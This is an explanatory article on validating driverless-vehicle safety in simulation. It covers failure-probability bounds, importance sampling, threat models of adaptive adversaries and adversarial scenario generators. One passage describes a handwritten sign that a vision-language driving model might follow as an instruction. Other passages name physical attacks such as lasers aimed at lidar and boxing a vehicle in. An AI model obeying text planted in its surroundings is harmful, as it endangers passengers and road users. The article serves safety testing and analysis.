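# Simulation-based safety validation and adaptive adversaries

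## What are simulation-based validation and adaptive adversaries?

Simulation-based safety validation means judging whether a machine is acceptably safe by running it, or its software, in a computer model of the world. Makers of self-driving cars, robots and aircraft systems rely on it heavily. An adaptive adversary is a person or program that studies a system, its defences or its tests and then chooses actions to make the system fail. The first idea comes from safety engineering and the second from computer security. Both ideas apply when a maker offers simulated tests as evidence that a machine is safe and strangers can approach, watch and interfere with that machine.

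A hypothetical driverless shuttle carries eight passengers along a fixed three-kilometre route between a railway station and a hospital. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, covers vehicles that run on a predefined route with fixed end points, as this one does. The shuttle's driving software and sensors are the system under test. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the maker says it will work, here the route, speeds up to 25 kilometres an hour, and any weather except snow.

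### One simulated test, step by step

A test starts from a scenario, which specifies the place, the weather, and the other road users and their movements. *ADVFUZZ* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024), a method for testing driving software, represents each scenario as a short set of values: the start and destination of the vehicle under test, the starting positions of the other cars, four numbers between 0 and 1 for rain, fog, wetness and cloud, the hour of the day, and a time limit of 50 seconds. For the shuttle, one scenario might be a pedestrian walking out from behind a parked van near the hospital, at dusk, in light rain. Some scenarios are rarer than others, and the probabilities that engineers assume for them form the scenario distribution, written P.

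The simulation toolchain (the simulator, its sensor, vehicle and traffic models, and the software that runs the tests) must then produce the signals that the shuttle's sensors would have picked up. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a testbed that rebuilds recorded streets as three-dimensional scenes, computes a camera image and a lidar sweep from the current positions of everything in the scene. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. The driving system receives those signals and returns a planned path. A vehicle model turns the plan into motion, the other road users move in response, and the next step starts from the new positions.

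Engineers need a rule for deciding whether the system passed a simulation run. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, state this rule as a safety property, ψ, that must hold throughout the run. In one of their examples, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Let x be everything the environment does to the system during the run, and let f be the simulation that turns x into a history of positions, s = f(x). The system fails if s violates ψ. If x is drawn from the probability distribution P, the failure probability is the chance that f(x) violates ψ.

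Even a simple rule such as "no collision" can mislead. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier search that produced 1,109 simulated crashes in 240 hours. Manual diagnosis showed that the other vehicles had caused all of them.

According to Corso and colleagues, engineers deem a system safe if they have adequately explored the possible disturbances and found no failure, or if they have estimated the failure probability and it is below an accepted threshold. The maker then includes the results in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

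### Replay, closed loop and real hardware

In the simplest simulated test, engineers feed a recording of a real drive to the driving software and look at the output. The European Commission calls this open-loop testing, because the system's actions don't affect the virtual environment. If the shuttle's software would have braked two seconds earlier than the recorded vehicle did, the recording continues unchanged. In closed-loop testing, braking changes the next camera image, and the simulated car behind may slow down.

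Some tests sit between the two. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes a benchmark that generates fresh sensor signals as the tested vehicle moves, while other road users repeat their recorded movements without reacting. To measure how this affects results, Li and colleagues ran four driving systems through 656 episodes with replayed traffic, then through the same episodes with traffic that brakes for the vehicle under test. Under replay, 195 episodes contained a collision that was not the tested system's fault, and 98% of these were rear-end collisions, typically a recorded car driving into a vehicle that had left its recorded path. Reacting traffic cut these 195 episodes to 9. Collisions that were the system's own fault rose from 113 to 139, but the change was not statistically significant. Li and colleagues did not test whether their reacting traffic matches real drivers, so the improvement is shown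 only for their traffic model.

Engineers can also include physical parts in a simulated test. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, they connect the final control computer, running the final software, to a simulated environment. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real vehicle moves on a track or test bed while some or all of its surroundings are virtual. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) warn that these labels do not specify which parts are real. They check six separately: the road and weather, the other road users, sensing, localization (working out where the vehicle is), the mechanics of steering and braking, and the control computer. Knowing which parts are real matters for security because, for example, feeding artificial camera signals to the shuttle's real computer tests the computer but not the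 lens.

### Why makers rely on simulation

The usual argument for simulation is that nobody can drive far enough. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles a fleet would need in order to show its safety by driving alone. Their benchmark was the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the chance of completing one mile without a death, then n miles without a death demonstrate that reliability with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ. Solving for n gives

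n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

and for 95% confidence the answer is 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

That is the easy case, because it assumes a perfect record. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe about 96 deaths. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars.

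The argument is weaker for reported injuries, which are far more common than deaths. For these, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough, and the same fleet could drive that in two months. The fleet size is also an assumption from 2016, and ten thousand cars at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks. But a maker needs permission to put that many cars on the road, and RAND's commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says it may be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many of the vehicles are already driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that a software change can require new evidence.

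Simulation also lets engineers repeat a rare and dangerous situation exactly and run thousands of copies in parallel, without putting pedestrians at risk. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a study of practitioners, found that most rely on closed-loop simulation before road testing because physical testing is expensive and complex. Kalra and Paddock listed simulation among the methods that should supplement driving, but warned that uncertainty would remain even with these methods.

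### Natural disturbances and adversaries

Kalra and Paddock's formula assigns every mile the same chance of failure. That simplification is tolerable for natural disturbances, which are hazards such as rain, glare and careless drivers that do not respond to the system's weaknesses. Low sun may dazzle the shuttle's camera at one bend, for example, but the sun's position does not depend on where the camera is weakest. The European Commission's rules list fog, rain, shadows and sunlight as operational disturbances, and also include foreseeable errors by passengers and other road users. Engineers can estimate how often such hazards occur from weather records and traffic data.

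*Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, is about cryptographic protocols, which identify users and authenticate transactions in exchanges of as few as two to five messages. Experts routinely found errors in well-known protocols years after publication, because a hostile opponent could alter the messages at will. Anderson and Needham compared designing these protocols to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". An adversary differs from bad luck because it can choose the timing, so an event with a one-in-a-billion probability under P may happen right away.

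The word "adversary" has a second meaning in the testing literature. Corso and colleagues use it for a search procedure that picks disturbances inside the simulator to find failures, an activity called adversarial scenario generation. Unlike a hostile person on the shuttle's route, this procedure can choose only from the disturbances that the toolchain offers.

### Three levels of threat model

How much an adversary can do depends on what they know, what they can reach and what they can change. A threat model specifies these three things. Three levels of capability are enough to separate most cases that matter for simulated tests.

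| Threat model | What the adversary has | Example with the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trick | One method, used without adjustment | Puts up an altered sign that fooled another make of vehicle |
| Querying adversary | The ability to try things, watch the response and adjust | Steps towards the kerb on twenty evenings and notes when the shuttle brakes |
| Test-aware adversary | The same ability, plus knowledge of the tests | Learns which scenarios the maker ran and looks for a situation outside them |

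The fixed trick is barely adaptive, since any studying that went into it is over, but it is a useful baseline. The querying adversary corresponds roughly to what NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls a black-box attacker with query access, who can submit inputs and see outputs but knows little or nothing else about the system. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind. White-box attacks are at the other end of its scale. They assume the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's design, and analysts use them to study the worst case. NIST's white-box category also includes adaptive attacks, where the analyst explicitly tracks what the attacker knows about the defences.

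An adversary may find it much easier to learn about the tests than about the software. The European Commission publishes its minimum test scenarios in an annex. They require a tested vehicle to cope with a vehicle ahead that brakes at 6 metres per second squared or more and, in a parking facility, with a hidden pedestrian who crosses its path at 5 kilometres an hour. Li and colleagues have released the code of their testbed. This openness lets outsiders check the work, but it also means that a maker can hardly assume that an adversary doesn't know the tests.

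### What a simulator leaves out

No simulator reproduces everything, and engineers don't need one to. The European Commission defines abstraction as selecting the essential aspects of a real system for a model and ignoring the rest, on the assumption that the omissions will not significantly affect the tool's intended use. Problems arise when an omitted aspect does affect the system under test. An unrendered condition is anything in the world that affects the system but that the simulator cannot produce. Some are ordinary, such as traffic lights and weather, which Li and colleagues had not yet modelled as of November 2026. An adversary can choose from a wider range of conditions, and three cases cover many of them.

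The first concerns sensor physics. Suppose somebody aims a laser at the shuttle's lidar. Li and colleagues compute each lidar distance from the point where a simulated ray meets a surface, and the strength of the echo from the surface's properties, the angle, the distance and the particular laser in the lidar unit. The calculation has no term for light from another source, so the attacker's light will not appear in any scenario, however many they run.

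Simulation tests can miss inputs whose effect depends on their meaning. Some driving systems now include vision-language models, which process text and images together, and such a system may treat a handwritten board reading "hospital stop closed, turn back" as an instruction. If the simulation toolchain offers only a fixed catalogue of official signs, tests can't include this board, even though the graphics engine could easily draw it. If an engineer adds free text to the catalogue, the simulator can render the board's sentence along with an enormous number of others, but nobody may ever have tried them.

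A simulation can also leave out behaviour, such as four people standing around the shuttle and staying there, or two drivers boxing it in at walking pace. Li and colleagues' simulated pedestrians can approach, wait, start, cross, hesitate, run and retreat, and their decisions to enter the road follow a model fitted to recordings of real pedestrians. Their simulated cars keep to recorded paths and brake when something blocks the way. Neither model includes people who obstruct a vehicle on purpose, although this is easy to do.

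The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in the simulator and how it behaves in the world. It can arise when the simulator leaves out a condition or reproduces it inaccurately. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm: false confidence, when the simulator is easier than the world and hides real failures, and false alarms, when it produces failures that would not occur in the world. Developers often try to make systems tolerate the gap through domain randomization, training them in many randomly varied simulations so that the real world looks like one more variation.

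### Three ways a guarantee can fail

Suppose the maker reports that the shuttle passed every simulated test, and a month later somebody deliberately makes it fail. This has three possible explanations, and each needs a different remedy.

The simulator may have omitted something the attack depended on. If the attacker used a laser and the sensor model cannot represent one, more test runs would not have revealed the attack. The maker needs a better sensor model or tests on the physical sensor.

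The search may have missed something it could have found. Perhaps the attacker wheeled a tall cabinet to the kerb at dusk and a pedestrian stepped out from behind it. The toolchain could simulate the cabinet, the dusk and the pedestrian, but the maker never ran them together. In this case the simulator was adequate, so the money should go into a more thorough search.

The adversary may also have changed after the test. The maker might have included the laser in its tests, found the weakness and installed a filter, only for the attacker to notice the filter and switch to a colour that passes through it. The tests were accurate for the attack that existed when the maker ran them. Part of the remedy is in-service monitoring, which means collecting safety data after deployment and acting on it, because the maker has to learn of the new attack before responding to it. A fixed trick can exploit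 an omission or a gap in the search, but discovering the filter and working around it takes at least a querying adversary.

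## What does a clean record in simulation prove?

Let the failing set F be the set of all scenarios in which the system violates its safety property, where a scenario includes everything the environment does during the run. The failure probability is P(F). If the system passes every test, its maker has found no member of F, but the number of tests still limits how large P(F) can plausibly be.

### The rule of three

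Suppose the shuttle's true failure probability is p and the maker runs n scenarios, each drawn independently from P. One run comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so all n come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million clean runs, the 95% upper bound on P(F) is about 3 in a million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles comes from the same equation.

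The 95% describes the test method, in that fewer than one in twenty such campaigns would finish without a failure if P(F) were above 3 in a million. *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) applies the equation to driving scenarios. Showing with 99% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than a tolerated 0.001 takes 4,603 clean runs.

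The result is an upper bound, and the true failure probability can be far lower. Drug regulators use the same rule when a side effect never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, warns that the rule can suggest a higher frequency than the real one. A shuttle with 300 clean runs gets a bound of 1% whether its failure probability is 1 in 200 or 1 in a billion.

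The derivation also requires the maker to draw test scenarios independently from the whole route, so a thousand variants of one hospital crossing don't count as a thousand draws. The system has to stay the same throughout, so strictly a software update restarts the count. If a run fails and engineers repair the fault, passing the same scenarios afterward is weaker evidence than passing them the first time would have been, because the engineers fitted the repair to those scenarios. They need to test the repaired system on newly drawn ones.

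The check must also detect failures when they happen. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a paper on medical evidence, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were for any "zero events" result. If the shuttle's safety property forbids only collisions, a run counts as clean even if the shuttle stops on a railway crossing and stays there.

Published guarantees have the same form. *QuantiVA* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driving system that, with 99.9% confidence, avoids a collision at least 99% of the time in one simulated emergency-braking scenario with varying speeds and weather. 688 runs without a collision would be enough to support that claim. QuantiVA instead fits a small neural network to the vehicle's safety margin and verifies the network, which also lets engineers divide the range of speeds and weather into safer and less safe regions. With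 either method, the guarantee allows collisions in up to 1% of braking events.

### Importance sampling

Estimating a small failure probability takes many more runs than bounding it. With n random runs and a failure probability of p, the relative error of the estimate is roughly 1/√(np). If p is one in a million, getting it to within about 10% takes 100 million runs, nearly all of them without a failure. Rare-event simulation methods reduce this number. Corso and colleagues treat rare-event simulation as a separate task from falsification, which looks for any failure, however improbable.

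The main technique is importance sampling. Engineers draw scenarios from a different distribution, q, in which dangerous situations are common, and then correct for having done so. Each failure counts with a weight equal to its probability under P divided by its probability under q:

P(F) ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/q(x) over the runs x that failed.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one shuttle trip in 10,000. The engineers make it happen on every second simulated trip, so each failure with the van has a weight of 1/5,000. If 1,000 runs produce 50 failures, all with the van, the estimated failure rate is (50 × 1/5,000) / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Random sampling would have taken about 100,000 runs to produce one such failure.

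For the estimate to be right on average, q must give some probability to every failing scenario that P allows. If q seldom produces scenarios from part of F, most estimates come out too low and an occasional one far too high. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They estimate rare outputs of language models, some as rare as one in a billion, by altering a copy of the model so that it produces the event more often. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, after accounting for training the altered copy. But with 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of their two models, the average 95th-percentile error was a factor of about 16.

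An importance-sampling estimate needs its own confidence bound, because the rule of three gives every run the same weight. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes a bound that holds for a finite number of samples.

### From simulated highways to test tracks

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied the idea to a complete driving system in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). They rebuilt about 2 kilometres of a Californian motorway in simulation and put five other cars around the one under test. Models trained on recordings of real traffic drove the five cars. P consisted of these models and assumed ranges of starting positions and speeds. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

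They found a good q with the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of scenarios, shifts q towards the most dangerous 1%, and repeats. Under the learned q, the tested car was boxed in and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. For one of the two driving systems, 1.3 million random runs put the probability of a dangerous event at 12.4 in a million. With 100,000 runs, the standard error was 14.1 in a million for random sampling and 8.9 in a million for the learned q. This comparison excludes the 100 rounds of 5,000 runs used to train q.

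Five years later, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*) reported much larger gains. In the simulation, the surrounding cars drive naturally almost all the time. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening car will make a hostile move, such as cutting in. Such a network is hard to train because so few moments are critical, so the researchers deleted the uncritical time steps, more than 99% of the total, from the training data. On a simulated two-lane highway, the number of tests needed for a given precision fell from 190 million to 91,000. They then drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks and reached the same precision after 156 tests on one and 117 on the other. Natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each.

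Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the result of simulating natural traffic directly. This does not show that the simulated traffic matches real traffic. The model varied vehicles and road layouts but left out weather. O'Kelly and colleagues likewise say that the probability is meaningful only to the extent that engineers can estimate P. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) adds that realistic testing pipelines rarely have the known reference distribution that classical importance sampling requires.

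The most direct successor models P more carefully. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while, then adjusts the rates of such lapses until the mix of crash types resembles real statistics. *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the simulated rate of 2.93 crashes per million miles with the real rate of 3.00 in Michigan crash data. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had tuned the model to crash statistics. The simulated human errors involve recognition, decisions, performance and sleep, and no driver intends harm.

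In simulated daytime city driving in dry weather, Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The developers fixed a fault that the tests exposed at certain roundabouts. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier version of the study, the simulation took around 3,500 test episodes and 936 hours.

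A second part of the same assessment certifies individual skills. It reaches high confidence from few runs by assuming that a vehicle that passes one case will also pass similar ones. Autoware.Universe avoided a collision in all 36 test cases in which another car cut in, each run three times, and so passed at a stated confidence of 95%. If the 36 cases had been independent draws from P, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 8% on the failure probability. Liu and colleagues instead chose the cases for coverage and difficulty. The assumption about similar cases may be reasonable for ordinary traffic, but an adversary will look for a place where a small change turns a pass into a failure.

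### When somebody chooses the scenario

If the shuttle's P(F) is one in a million, the probability that a million independent runs all come out clean is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so a clean record doesn't show that F is empty. Under natural conditions this hardly matters, because a scenario in F comes up only about once in a million. But a person who knows one scenario in F and can always set it up can make the shuttle fail every time, however small P(F) is.

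Feng and colleagues found that in natural simulated traffic, the tested car crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million tests. When other cars made hostile moves at chosen moments, the crash rate before weighting was 3.2 in every 1,000, about 20,000 times as high, although those cars could only accelerate, brake and change lanes. The researchers designed their method to give a precise estimate, so a driver who simply wanted a crash might cause more. Weighting brings the figure back down by discounting each crash according to how rarely its circumstances arise by chance. That is correct for estimating accidents, but it gives the same discount to moves that a hostile driver would make on purpose.

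Errors in perception can have an even larger effect. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial driverless truck by adding errors to the perceived position of another vehicle as it cut in. Errors drawn at random from an assumed distribution caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, which bounds the failure probability at 0.15%. When a trained search procedure chose the errors, 94.6% of 300 runs ended in a collision. The two results are compatible because the procedure could pick sequences of errors that would almost never occur by chance. To do the same on a road, an attacker would have to control what the truck perceives from moment to moment.

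An adversary's advantage therefore depends on information. Someone who samples scenarios at random from P needs a million attempts on average to find a one-in-a-million failure, the same as the maker. Feedback shortens the search. The cross-entropy method works because near misses show which changes to a scenario make it more dangerous, and a person on the pavement can get similar feedback by watching how late the shuttle brakes.

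Engineers can leave the scenario probabilities P out of the assessment. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring the volume of the dangerous region, with every scenario counting equally, and shows that the crash rate is this volume weighted by the probabilities. This measure needs no traffic data and does not shrink when a danger is rare. But it is still an average over scenarios, and an adversary needs only one dangerous scenario.

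### Bounds that allow the distribution to change

A distributionally robust bound is the highest failure probability under any distribution Q within a set distance of P. It therefore applies even if scenarios in use do not follow P exactly, as long as their distribution is within that distance. A common measure is the Kullback-Leibler distance, the average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over scenarios drawn from Q. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q gives more probability to scenarios that are rare under P.

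Let p be P(F), and suppose the scenarios change so that the failure probability rises to a. The smallest change that achieves this multiplies the probability of everything in F by a/p and scales everything else down by a common factor. Its distance from P is

a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

For a bound with radius r, the worst case is the largest a for which this expression is at most r. With p at one in a million, the numbers are as follows.

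| Distance allowed from P | Highest possible failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| 0.006 | 0.1% |
| 0.08 | 1% |
| 1.06 | 10% |
| 6.2 | 50% |
| 13.8 | 100% |

A distance of 0.08, about that between a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and a fair one, is enough to multiply the worst-case failure probability by 10,000. So a robust bound is useful for modest changes, such as a new bus timetable that brings more pedestrians to the hospital stop at dusk. The maker can estimate a sensible radius for such changes by comparing traffic from different months.

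In the last row, Q puts all its probability on F. Every failing scenario is then 1/P(F) times as likely as before, so the distance is ln(1/P(F)), here ln(1,000,000) = 13.8. No distribution confined to F is closer to P. This Q is also the ideal q for importance sampling, as O'Kelly and colleagues define it, but nobody can construct it without knowing P(F). After a million clean runs, the maker can say with 95% confidence only that P(F) is below 3 in a million, which puts the distance at 12.7 or more.

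The distance of 13.8 measures how unusual the scenarios would be under P, not how hard the attack is, and a very unusual scenario can be easy to create. Hardly anybody leaves a tall cabinet at the kerb by accident, but anyone with a trolley can put one there. Extra safety also adds little distance. Reducing P(F) from one in a million to one in a billion raises it only from 13.8 to 20.7.

If the simulator never produces a condition, its probability under P is zero, and the ratio Q/P has no finite value there. If the laser aimed at the shuttle's lidar has any probability under Q, even one in a billion, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P is infinite, so a bound of any finite radius excludes Q. Importance sampling can't help either, because it only reweights runs that the toolchain can perform.

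Sometimes P is zero only because the engineers chose narrow ranges. In the motorway study by O'Kelly and colleagues, every car starts at 10 to 20 metres per second, so a stationary car at the start has probability zero, even though any driving simulator can render one. Widening the range fixes this, whereas the laser requires a new sensor model or a test on the physical lidar.

### What the bound does claim

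Defenders of simulated testing can reply that none of this refutes the bound. For the shuttle, the claim is with 95% confidence that this version of the driving software violates its safety property in at most 3 of every million scenarios drawn from P when run in this toolchain. If the runs were independent draws and the check worked, this claim is valid even though an attack exists.

The claim is also useful. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that demanding safety in every scenario is unreasonable, because other drivers can cause a crash whatever the tested car does, and that engineers should instead estimate how likely an accident is in standard traffic. Comparing the car with human drivers requires such an estimate, since human crash rates also come from ordinary traffic. Most trips involve no attacker, so P is the relevant distribution for them, to the extent that simulated results carry over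 to the road.

A maker can extend the claim to attacks by adding a premise about how often they happen. Suppose each scenario is one trip and attackers interfere with at most a share s of trips. Even if every attack succeeds, including those the simulator leaves out, such as lasers, the overall failure probability is at most P(F) + s. If s is 1 in 10,000, the bound after a million clean runs is 103 failures per million trips, and attacks account for 100 of them. More clean runs can reduce only the other 3. The maker has to get s from outside the simulator, and past records are a poor guide to it because a trick that works on one shuttle may spread to every shuttle of the same model.

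## Can a search for failures inside the simulator stand in for an adversary?

Adversarial scenario generation lets the maker learn from near misses, just as an attacker does by watching the shuttle. A maker that runs such a search for weeks and repairs every fault it finds may believe that its tests have accounted for adversaries.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues describe one form of this search in detail in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). They developed it on prototypes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars.

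The method treats a scenario as a series of decisions. At each time step, a search procedure picks a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind or a change in another car's speed. The simulator then moves forward one step, and the system under test responds. The procedure receives a score at the end of each run, and over many runs it learns which choices raise the score. This is reinforcement learning, which engineers often use to train robots, but here the learner controls the surroundings instead of the robot.

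The score has two parts:

score = the sum of log p(x | s) over all steps, plus R if the run ends in a failure, or minus d if it does not.

Here p(x | s) is the probability that engineers assign to disturbance x when the simulation is in state s, R is a fixed reward, and d is the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from a failure. The procedure uses d to distinguish near misses from harmless runs. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so every unlikely disturbance lowers the score. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the best-scoring failure is also the most probable one if R is large enough.

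Lee and colleagues include the probabilities because some sequence of events can almost always cause a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the tested car's lane too late for any driving system to avoid a crash. A search that rewarded only collisions could keep returning crashes like this.

To choose disturbances, Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which records its earlier choices as a branching tree. At each branching point it follows the branch with the highest value of

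Q + c √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average score of earlier runs through that branch, N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of visits to the branch, and c is a constant. The second term is large for branches that the search has rarely tried, so it keeps returning to them. The search doesn't need to see inside the system either. It can pick seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and the same seeds always reproduce the same run.

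*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* replaced the tree with a neural network, which found failures that were more probable, with less effort. Both versions need the probabilities p. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* that many simulators don't supply them. Their method estimates the probabilities from the perception errors that a vehicle makes in simulation.

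### One search on the shuttle

Suppose the shuttle is waiting to turn left out of the hospital drive, in a country where traffic drives on the right. Two simulated cars approach from the left, car A first and car B a few seconds later. If nothing unusual happens, the shuttle waits for A to pass, pulls out ahead of B and clears it by 5 metres.

The search covers six seconds in half-second steps. At each step, each car does one of seven things: it drives normally (probability 0.976), speeds up or slows down moderately (0.01 each), speeds up or slows down hard (0.001 each), switches its indicator on or off (0.001), or changes whether it will turn (0.001). These probabilities come from *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) by Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, who set them by hand because they had no traffic data. Two cars and twelve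 steps make 24 choices, or about 2 × 10²⁰ possible sequences.

Let R be 100 and let d be 5 points for every metre of the smallest gap. Four of the runs might look like this.

| What the simulated cars do | Sum of log p | Smallest gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | −0.6 | 5 m | −25.6 |
| B speeds up moderately for half a second | −5.2 | 2.2 m | −16.2 |
| B speeds up moderately for a full second | −9.7 | collision | 90.3 |
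| A indicates right, then drives straight on | −7.5 | collision | 92.5 |

The half-second speed-up scores better than the normal run, so the search tries more runs like it and soon finds the first collision. It finds the second by exploring branches it has rarely tried. In the second collision, the shuttle's software predicts from A's indicator that A will turn into the hospital drive, so the shuttle pulls out in front of it. The search returns this failure because it is about ten times as probable as the other. Random sampling would produce this exact sequence about once in 1,750 runs.

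The failures in the example resemble real results. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer tested a simulated vehicle making a left turn. Their search method works backwards from collisions to estimate the chance of failure from each state. With one other car on the road, 0.8% of runs ended in a collision under random sampling and 16.7% under their search. In the failure they show, the other car speeds up early. With four other cars, the rates were 0.11% and 22.2%, and in the failure they show, a car indicates a turn but then drives straight on.

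### Language models and optimised trajectories

Adaptive stress testing builds a scenario one step at a time, but a program can also start from a complete scenario and change it. A trajectory is a list of positions, so the program can calculate how moving each position slightly would change a measure of danger, then shift all the positions in the direction that increases the danger, called the gradient. AdvSim, which optimises the trajectories of other road users, is a common baseline for newer generators.

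*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents ScenGE, a scenario generator that combines a language model with gradients. Given a description of a harmless traffic scene, the language model adds one threatening road user, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck. It draws on 27 driving regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 types of situation that precede crashes. ScenGE then adds ten background vehicles and uses gradients to adjust the trajectories of four, moving them closer to the tested vehicle and into its line of sight to the threat. A smoothness term discourages abrupt movements.

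The researchers generated 800 scenarios with each method in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and tested three driving models trained by reinforcement learning. The average collision rate was 82.0% with ScenGE, 75.1% with ChatScene, the best of five baselines, and 41.7% with AdvSim. The headline improvement of 31.96 percentage points compares ScenGE with the average of the five baselines, while its lead over ChatScene is about 7 points. Adding attackers did not always raise the collision rate, which fell to 78.1% with six adjusted vehicles. The researchers suggest that the vehicles may have got in each other's way and that the tested car may have become more cautious.

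They also staged two of the scenarios on a closed road with a real automated car, 15 times each. The car failed to react in time to the emerging pedestrian in 73.3% of runs and to avoid a scooter during a left turn in 60%. The researchers don't name the car or report how often it fails in easier versions of the same situations.

### Diffusion models and the question of blame

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise, step by step, into something that resembles its training data. When trained on recorded traffic, it produces realistic trajectories, and a generator can steer the steps towards a collision. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first selects the few vehicles best placed to cause trouble and steers only those. Its objective combines the danger of the outcome with a penalty for stronger steering. The paper shows that this penalty equals the Kullback-Leibler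 divergence between the steered traffic and the model's normal traffic. The same measure sets the radius of a distributionally robust bound.

On nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving, 60.29% of the method's scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 51.28% for STRIVE, the strongest of five baselines. On a second dataset, nuPlan, the rate was 78.57%, compared with 57.14% for the only baseline. The method also found different weaknesses in different driving systems. A rule-based planner was hit mostly from the side. A partly learned planner crashed half as often, but at a relative speed of 19.7 metres per second instead of about 2.

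A high collision rate can be poor evidence about the system under test if no driver could have avoided the collisions. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a framework, CARS. At every step, a classifier scores the surrounding vehicles and makes the most threatening one the attacker. A diffusion model drives the attacker, after reinforcement learning that rewards it for closing in on the tested car and hitting it. After a collision, the researchers replay the attacker's trajectory against a model of a careful and competent driver, based on a UN regulation for automated lane keeping. The collision counts against the tested system only if the careful and competent driver avoids it.

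On nuScenes, 88.7% of the collisions that CARS generated passed this test, compared with 44.8% for the best outside baseline and 7.3% for STRIVE. STRIVE, which came second on collision rate in Guo and colleagues' comparison, therefore mostly produced crashes that a competent driver could not have avoided either, at least against the driving system that Xiao and colleagues tested. The result depends somewhat on the model driver. With two alternative models, the share for CARS was 79.7% and 97.1%, and 73.8% of its collisions passed under all three. On German roundabouts, the share for CARS fell to 57.5% under the main model, partly because the model driver can only brake, which helps less when vehicles approach from the side.

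### What a search contributes

These programs do find faults that matter for security. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) searched for faults in the planning software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. They found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests and traced them to 15 root causes. One is that Apollo does not change lanes near a junction, so someone could trap the car there indefinitely by parking in front of it. The researchers patched four of the root causes, and those failures disappeared without apparent side effects.

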